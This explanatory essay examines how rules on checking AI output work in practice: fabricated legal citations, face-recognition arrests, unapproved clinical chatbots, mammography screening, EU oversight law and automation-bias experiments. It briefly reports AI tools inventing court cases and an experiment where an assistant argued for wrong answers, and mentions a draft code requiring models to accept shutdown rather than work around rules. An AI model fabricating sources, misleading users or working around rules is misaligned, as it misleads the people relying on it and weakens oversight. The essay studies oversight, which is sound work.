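In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described its rules for using AI. Its lawyers cannot use generative AI until they complete two training modules, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every AI answer and citation independently. The people who prepared this motion did not do so. The firm's general review of citations, which applies whether or not anyone has used AI, also missed the errors, and another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out.

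Above the Law (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter*, counted about 40 corrections to the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and related documents, some of them to quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. Others fixed ordinary human slips, so the total overstates the AI tool's errors. Above the Law suspects that people edit more lightly when they come late to a finished draft. This may be true here, but the firm did not explain why its lawyers had skipped the check.

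The firm blocked lawyers from using the tool until they had completed the training, but it had no technical limit to stop them from filing a motion without doing the verification. The training rule was much easier to enforce, since a computer can record that someone has finished a module, and it was also much less directly connected to the harm.

This one motion cannot show how often the firm's lawyers skip the check, because a skipped check goes unnoticed when the brief's citations happen to be right.

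### When a face match is only a lead

Police departments use face-recognition software to search stored photographs for people who look like someone in a picture, often one from a security camera. Many departments have a rule that a match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

In Jacksonville, Florida, police treated candidate matches from facial recognition as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and arrested the wrong people (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a report on a lawsuit from June 2026, cites over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The American Civil Liberties Union had counted 14 publicly known cases in the United States by April.

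The fourteenth was Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant for bank fraud. According to her lawyers, she had never been to Maryland, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article that describes her case, proposes that investigators ignore the software's suggestion and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

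Fourteen is a small number for a country the size of the United States, but it is a minimum, because people who never learn that software supplied their name have no reason to complain about it. Published police figures can also make the rule look less necessary than it is. In a trial of live face recognition, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and reported eight incorrect alerts, which they expressed as 0.0009 percent of the faces. But there were only 209 alerts, so about 4 percent of them were wrong, and this is the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to check one.

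In England and Wales, many officers do not know the rule on face recognition matches well enough to follow it. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). A match is not legal evidence of identification, but in a government survey of 779 users of the national police database, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year (Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*). Only 13 percent of eligible users answered, and those who did may know more about the subject than those who did not.

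Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. That is reassuring only if somebody is looking. British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, and each force is supposed to audit 1 percent of its records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results:

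| What forces did about the required audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1 percent | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not open the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Twelve forces audited at least the minimum number of records. This count includes forces that audited more than required, because extra auditing poses little danger to the public. For most of the other forces, the audit does not show whether officers follow the rule.

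In New York's police department, a colleague must also review the match and a supervisor must approve it before an investigator receives a name. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the city's watchdog found about 33 percent of searches by the department's Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. The written requirement was ambiguous, so some of these may not have been breaches. Police units had also failed to document the reviews by colleagues, so it was difficult to establish whether those reviews had happened.

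One New York investigator got around the police department's restrictions by asking a fire department official to run a search on Clearview AI, another face-recognition service. A judge later found that this clearly broke police policy. The episode shows how easily someone can evade a ban on a tool when a colleague elsewhere has access to it.

### Doctors using tools that nobody approved

Doctors can evade a ban even more easily, by using their own phones. Under EU law, software for diagnosis or treatment must pass a formal assessment before anyone uses it on patients, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT have not done so. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, July 2026) analysed what 357 Swedish physicians wrote about their use of AI. Many described using ChatGPT, mainly through personal accounts on their own devices.

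Some physicians entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results into ChatGPT, without identifying details, and asked for possible diagnoses. Others used it to recall rare conditions or to get a second opinion. One had it turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Several had programmed their own tools.

Petersson and colleagues asked physicians how AI had changed their work and what the obstacles were, and the unauthorised use turned up when they began sorting the answers. The admissions are more believable because the researchers weren't looking for them. But the survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show what share of Swedish doctors break the rules. The answers also date from December 2023 and January 2024. Since then, hospitals have had time to buy approved tools, and chatbots have improved a great deal.

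The physicians mostly turned to ChatGPT because the hospital's systems did not give them what they needed. Petersson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not rely on prohibition alone. This is sensible, though the study did not measure patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether the ban would have protected people if doctors had obeyed it. The ban clearly kept the practice hidden. If a chatbot omitted a finding from one of those radiology letters, the hospital would have no record that AI had been involved.

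### A trial in which the score set the number of readers

Breast screening offers the best evidence that a fixed rule about AI output can protect people. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial recruited more than 105,000 women and randomly assigned half of them to a procedure in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists still decided which women to call back.

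The procedure reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that it also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under normal reading. The share of women with false alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is how many women with a clear result develop cancer before their next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no worse within a set margin, and it did. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly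 cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups.

The trial used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and has not shown whether fewer women die. It also tested the scores, the marks and the routing rule together, so the rule's own contribution is unknown. Researchers were watching closely, and the Ontario study of surgical checklists suggests that effects may shrink once everybody adopts a procedure. Even so, MASAI is far stronger evidence than exists for the other rules, because it compared similar groups and counted the harm that the rule was supposed to prevent.

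### Why some rules hold

The rules differ most in what happens when somebody ignores them.

| Rule | Can the work go ahead if someone skips the step? | Who can see that they skipped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every AI-written citation | Yes | Opposing lawyers and the judge, after filing |
| Treat a face match only as a lead | Yes | A supervisor or auditor, if officers keep records |
| Do not use unapproved AI on patients | Yes | Almost nobody |
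| Let the score set the number of readers | Only if someone overrides the routing | Anyone who compares scores with readings |

Only the screening rule comes close to a technical limit. Courts could make citation checking a technical limit too, because a program can look up whether a case exists. Hicks's organization, Free Law Project, offers free tools that check AI's work against court records, and a court or law firm could refuse any brief that had not passed such a check. This would stop most invented cases, but a lawyer could still cite a real case that does not support the argument. Only requiring lawyers to declare in a box that their citations are correct would add little to the policy Sullivan & Cromwell already had.

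Specialist software does not remove the need for the check either. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produced false material 17 to 33 percent of the time. Products made for lawyers also appear in Charlotin's database. Newer versions may do better.

The time needed for checking also matters. A face search takes seconds, but finding a witness or checking an alibi can take days. In MASAI, the single readings freed more than enough of the radiologists' time for second readings of high-risk scans. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency one, so haste may have been a factor, though the firm did not mention it. None of these cases tested the effect of time separately. An employer could do so by giving some staff protected time for checks and comparing their completion rate with that of other staff.

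A false citation is easy to detect because anyone can look it up, and the lawyer on the other side has every reason to. Sullivan & Cromwell's errors came to light this way within about a week. Yet more than two thousand court decisions show that the risk of public embarrassment does not stop everyone, especially people who do not know that AI tools invent cases. Others can correct a visible error and courts can punish it, but often only after the opposing side has spent time and money on it. With face recognition, an arrest may come before anybody outside the investigation looks at the evidence. Detroit agreed in a 2024 legal settlement that its police would need independent evidence beyond the software's lead to get a warrant, which gives someone outside the investigation a chance to refuse to let the case proceed.

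Even the screening rule could do harm while everyone followed it. If a new version of the AI system gave low scores to a certain kind of tumour, the rule would send each of those scans to only one reader. A clinic would therefore have to test each new version. Defenders of adaptation would add that radiologists must stay skilled enough to notice when the scores look wrong.

### What EU law requires

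The EU's AI Act sets legal rules for both the design and the use of AI systems. Its Article 14, on human oversight, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026, *Human factors in the age of AI*). The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

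Organizations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, have duties of their own under Article 26. They must:

- use the system according to the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how it works, and suspend its use and tell the maker if it seems to present a serious risk
- keep the logs it generates for at least six months, where they control those logs.

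The Act has stricter rules for face recognition. When police search recorded images for a person, they may not make any decision that harms that person legally based only on the software's output. Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although a government can exempt the police if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

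None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The separate requirement to assess medical software before clinical use, which the Swedish physicians bypassed, already applies.

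The logs should make some breaches easier to see, and an overseer with real authority could stop an action, which Hart could not do at the Nevada hospital. The weak point is time, because the Act requires "support" for overseers but sets no minimum time for a check. A company could appoint a qualified person and give them four hundred outputs an hour to check. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but Vatn and Myklebust describe the lack of standards on human factors in modern AI as a significant and unresolved gap.

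### Rules addressed to the model

Companies also write rules for the AI system itself to follow, and two recent codes differ in much the same way as the first two views of safety. Microsoft's draft code from September 2026 ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In October, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, though within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Given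 an unusual discharge letter, a model that followed OpenAI's approach would have more room to work out what the doctor wanted, while one that strictly followed Microsoft's would stop when a rule blocked it, which is easier for the doctor to notice. Either code protects patients only as far as training makes the model follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when it published it.

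## Do people catch wrong AI output, and can they go on doing so?

Most rules about AI output, including the EU's requirement for human oversight, rely on somebody noticing when the output is wrong. This makes operator judgement a safeguard, and an organization can test it like an alarm, by measuring how often operators catch wrong output and how often they flag correct output as wrong.

### What agreement hides

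Two numbers describe how well somebody checks AI output. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person detects and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects or spoils. Somebody can easily do well on the first by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything.

Recording how often staff agree with the AI system is much easier, because nobody has to find out who was right. But the agreement rate is very weak evidence about either number. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 discharge letters, 50 of which are wrong, and three doctors each check all 1,000.

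| Doctor | Wrong letters corrected | Correct letters spoiled | Agreement with the AI | Letters right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% | 950 |
| Changes 78 letters with some skill | 40 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 92.2% | 952 |
| Changes 78 letters almost at random | 4 of 50 | 74 of 950 | 92.2% | 880 |

The two doctors who each change 78 letters agree with the AI equally often, but one catches 80 percent of its errors and the other catches 8 percent. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The doctor who accepts everything finishes with almost as many correct letters as the skilled one, but lets through all 50 of the AI's errors instead of 10. If those errors are missing allergies and the skilled doctor's own mistakes are trivial, the skilled doctor's patients are much safer.

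### The hotline that showed the wrong scores

A software fault created a rare chance to study whether people catch wrong output in real work. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a program that scored the risk in each call from 1 to 20. Staff used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. If the program scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

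The program sometimes received zeros instead of a family's real history, so some of the scores it showed staff were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff were good at spotting families whose scores were too low. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 should have been higher, they sent almost 60 percent of the calls for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of other calls with the same displayed scores. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

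They did less well when the program overestimated the risk. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls the program marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake, which is not a large difference.

These figures are only approximate catch rates, because a recalculated score is still a prediction. Staff could also have good reasons for rejecting a correctly calculated score, such as a recent investigation of the same family. They may not have realized that any scores were wrong, but they had enough evidence of their own to reach a different conclusion, which was just as good for the family.

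### When the AI is better than the person checking it

The hotline staff had experience making these decisions without a score. In many experiments, the people checking the AI are worse at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision.

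On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73 percent accurate on each task. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own and 69 percent with help, which was less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

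If that is right, human checking will become less useful as AI systems improve, at least where the person only gives a second opinion on the same question. *AutoAnalysis*, a successor study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

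Both analyses measure average performance, which is not the same as safety. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more small mistakes to avoid one that kills a patient.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results translate into the two numbers like this:

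| Radiologists | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% |

Experience more than doubled the rate at which radiologists caught wrong suggestions and made little difference to how often they overrode correct ones. But even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. This is strong evidence of automation bias, though a real product might make different errors and make them less often.

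Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors usually choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of such optional advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the patients.

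Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those offered flawed advice. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages cover all six patients, but the advice was flawed for only three, so the harm on those three was probably about twice as large. If the groups did equally well on the other three, and all six were equally difficult, physicians got about 62 percent of diagnoses right when the AI was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never read the bad advice.

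The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Another experiment, reported in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI support reduced accuracy well below the level they achieved without support.

The most detailed figures come from a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

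The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong 92 times and that the physicians caught 31 of those errors (34 percent), finishing with the right answer. The AI was right 644 times, and the physicians wrongly overrode it in 67 of those cases (10 percent). The AI alone would have scored 87.5 percent, better than the physicians did with its help.

Chanda and colleagues report a higher figure for resisting wrong advice, 64.6 percent, because they count only the 48 cases in which the physician had already answered correctly. In the other 44 cases, the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, and no physician then found the right answer. This seriously limits human checking, because people rarely correct an error on a question they would have got wrong themselves.

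All of these experiments used test cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in ordinary practice, looked for signs that doctors adopted a chatbot's assessments without question. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from the notes of those who didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The trial also included no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often doctors catch errors.

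### What raises the catch rate

Unlike most participants in these experiments, the hotline staff had evidence that did not come through the AI. They could listen to the caller and read the county's records, which were correct even when the program misread them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a main reason for the staff's success, along with their practice in interpreting those records before the program arrived. New staff who have only worked with a score may not do as well.

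An AI system's own sources are a poor substitute. The skin-disease physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. But the pattern is plausible, because a system can find a passage that seems to support a wrong conclusion. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

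Warnings about AI errors may help if they come from a source other than the AI giving the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light's own effect is unknown. The light could also do harm if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake and it showed green.

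People also need to find out which outputs were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer every time. It persuaded them 21 percent of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48 percent of the time if they did not. The second rate was no lower than that of an assistant that was always right. Students in an earlier test did no better than guessing on the questions, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. A doctor signing discharge letters has more relevant knowledge, but may go for months without learning which letters were wrong.

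Judging a case before seeing the AI's output makes the person's first opinion independent, but the evidence that this helps people catch errors is weaker than one might expect. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarizes, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The skin-disease physicians always answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about a third of the cases where they could. Answering first also leaves a record of what the person would have done without AI, which an employer needs to see whether the AI is changing good answers into bad ones.

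Time pressure almost certainly matters, but these trials did not vary it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure increased overreliance, and note that hotline staff had time to inspect the records. People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Finally, the person needs the authority to act. Hotline staff could refuse a mandatory flag with a supervisor's approval, and did so for a third of these flags. Hart could only refuse, so after the error was detected, a physician had to correct it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* lists this authority, which it calls "causal power", as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must also have access to the relevant facts, be in control of their own actions and intend to do the job properly.

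Training is missing from this list because the evidence does not show whether it helps. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their 20-hour course, but all of them had taken it, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

### False assurance

Ben Green (2022), who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies give agencies the confidence to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green has also pointed to practical obstacles, including reviewers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

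Safety engineers have reached a similar view from their own experience. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, find that proposals for managing AI risk rely too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. All three work for Equinor, a Norwegian energy company that uses safety barriers to manage the risk of fires and explosions. Some barriers are technical, such as a system that shuts down equipment, and others are tasks for operators. The company defines both for each installation, and engineers examine what each barrier depends on. Ringstad and colleagues want AI to fit into that system, with human review of its output as one barrier among several, each with known weaknesses.

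False assurance is dangerous because it can lead a hospital to leave out safeguards it needs. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors a year and the hospital assumes that its doctors will catch 95. If they catch 34 percent, as the skin-disease physicians did, 66 errors will reach patients instead of five. A hospital that knew this might still use the system, but it would probably add a technical limit or another check.

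*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers the best reply. Research on oversight has produced mixed results, so the paper tries to establish when oversight works instead of giving up on it. This approach is supported by the Allegheny hotline, where staff corrected many of the program's errors in real, difficult cases. The test questions in the skin-disease study contained everything the AI needed, but on a ward, only people can see some of the evidence, such as the catheter Hart found. Removing them because an AI does better on written questions would also remove that evidence.

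The two sides are closer than they first appear. Green would still allow human oversight, but wants agencies to show evidence that it will work before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit their case for democratic approval. Anyone who believes that oversight works under the right conditions should be willing to test whether those conditions exist. Until an organization has run that test, it should not count on its staff to catch most errors, and should not relax its other safeguards because a person is checking.

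### Whether the skill lasts

A hospital's doctors could do well on a test today but catch less in three years. Studies of colonoscopy offer the most direct evidence on this. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctor still has to notice whatever the system misses.

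Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those the centres later performed without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

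Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several other possible explanations. The patients before and after were different people, and it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. If doctors used AI for the patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

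The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. This makes the fall harder to explain away. Detection fell most in the centres that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average with or without AI, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' view that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable (The Hospitalist).

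A Norwegian trial gives a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
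|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and three of the less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss.

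Both studies may be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that abandons its system, but not one that keeps it, because doctors there need to notice what the AI misses during daily use. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

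A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at it improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The evidence does not show that AI inevitably erodes skill, but one worrying result among experienced doctors remains unexplained. A hospital can check for loss of skill by regularly scheduling some colonoscopies without AI and tracking what its doctors find.

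### The competence shadow

Some AI output may weaken a person's judgement before their skills have had time to fade. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers safety engineers who start from an AI-generated list of ways a machine could hurt somebody. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss how a person with dementia would react to the robot. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineers no longer think of because of the list.

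Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for the share of the engineer's ability that remains:

- **Scope framing (0.8).** The list suggests what counts as a hazard, so the engineer finds it harder to think of other kinds.
- **Attention (0.3).** The engineer spends about 70 percent of the effort verifying the AI's items and only 30 percent looking for new ones.
- **Confidence (0.7).** An engineer who finds a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt it, and drops about 30 percent of such findings.
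- **Time (0.6).** Managers see that the AI produces a list in minutes, and cut the time for the analysis by 40 percent.

Multiplied together, these leave the engineer with about 10 percent of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Suppose the engineer would find 85 percent of hazards alone and the AI finds 65 percent. The engineer with the list then finds:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

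So AI help reduces the result from 85 to 68 percent. Siddique chose the numbers as illustrations and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formula also assumes that the hazards the AI misses are no harder for the engineer than the rest. The same problem affects any calculation of how often a person and an AI will miss the same thing.

The mechanisms would do more damage if their losses added up than if they multiplied, whereas Siddique claims that multiplying does far more. The separate losses are 20, 70, 30 and 40 percent. They add up to 160 percent, which would leave the engineer with no ability, while multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss leaves some. The mechanisms might also overlap, since an engineer who spends little time looking for new hazards may miss the same ones that the AI's framing would have hidden. If they overlap completely, the total loss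 is only the largest one, 70 percent.

| How the losses combine | Ability left | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | None | 65% |
| They multiply | 10% | 68% |
| They overlap completely | 30% | 74% |
| The engineer works without AI | 100% | 85% |

With these numbers, the AI's list does harm however the losses are combined. To match the 85 percent of hazards they would find without the list, the engineer has to keep at least 67 percent of their normal ability, and the attention figure of 0.3 alone puts them below that. So the conclusion depends more on that guess than on multiplying the losses. The guess is probably too pessimistic, because the engineer is likely to find more hazards in the first hour of looking than in the fourth, so with 30 percent of the effort they should find more than 30 percent of them.

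Multiplication also conflicts with Siddique's description of time pressure, which is supposed to make the other three mechanisms worse. If it does, their values change with the time available, and the real loss would be greater than the product. Siddique also gives the wrong threshold for safe use, stating that the AI must find at least 74 percent of hazards for this arrangement to do no harm, when the formula gives 84 percent.

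These problems weaken the numbers more than the practical advice. Siddique recommends that engineers first make their own list and then ask the AI what is missing, so that the AI cannot frame their search. In the model, this raises the result to 90 percent. Having people and AI work separately and then combine their lists gives 88 percent, though that figure assumes three engineers instead of one. Using the AI only for formatting and paperwork gives 84 percent. The trial by Everett and colleagues is a reason for caution about this ranking, because its physicians also improved when the AI went first. But they were diagnosing patients, and judging a proposed diagnosis may be easier than noticing what a long list leaves out.

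An experiment could settle how the losses combine. Researchers would give engineers a machine with known hazards and an AI-generated hazard list that omits some of them. Half of the engineers would see the list before starting, and half only after making their own. Within each half, some would have the full time and others 60 percent of it. Suppose that seeing the list first makes engineers find half as many of the omitted hazards as they otherwise would, and that the shorter time alone makes them find 60 percent as many. Engineers facing both should find 30 percent as many if the effects multiply, 10 percent if the losses add up, and 50 percent if they overlap completely.

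## Do workers' own adaptations to AI make the work safer?

An engineering firm could make a rule of Siddique's advice to list hazards before looking at the AI's list. But people who use AI every day also develop habits that no procedure describes. Researchers watched nurses develop such habits at Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, after the hospital introduced an AI system called Sepsis Watch in November 2018.

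### The phone calls behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes the workflow the system's designers planned. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, working away from the emergency department, sees each patient as a coloured card on a tablet. If the card shows a high risk, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse makes sure staff order and complete the standard treatment.

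The phone call was much harder than it looked in the plan. The nurses had not seen the patients and often did not know the physicians, and phoning a physician to suggest a diagnosis reversed the usual hierarchy. At first, some physicians asked whether the call was about a lawsuit. One complained that every call disrupted the work. Another could expect a call about an hour after ordering blood cultures, although a physician who orders them is already considering an infection.

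The nurses worked out how to make calls that physicians would listen to. One had a script that mentioned the patient's symptoms and the tests already done, to show it was not a cold call. The nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with two people who worked on the project. They called when physicians were likely to be receptive, and sometimes discussed several patients in one call to avoid repeated interruptions (HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*). Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 ethnography of the project, call this "repair work" because the new system had upset relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them.

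The official workflow listed the call as a single step, so it included none of this. Another hospital could have copied the model, the tablet and the workflow, and found that its physicians ignored the calls.

It is less clear whether the nurses' work protected patients. Managers reported dramatic improvements in care, according to Royer's (2020) summary, which shares the study's title, *Repairing Innovation*. But Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped simply by reminding physicians about sepsis, regardless of what the model's alerts added. Sandhu's evidence comes from interviews with 15 nurses and physicians, four of whom had helped develop the program, not from patients' outcomes.

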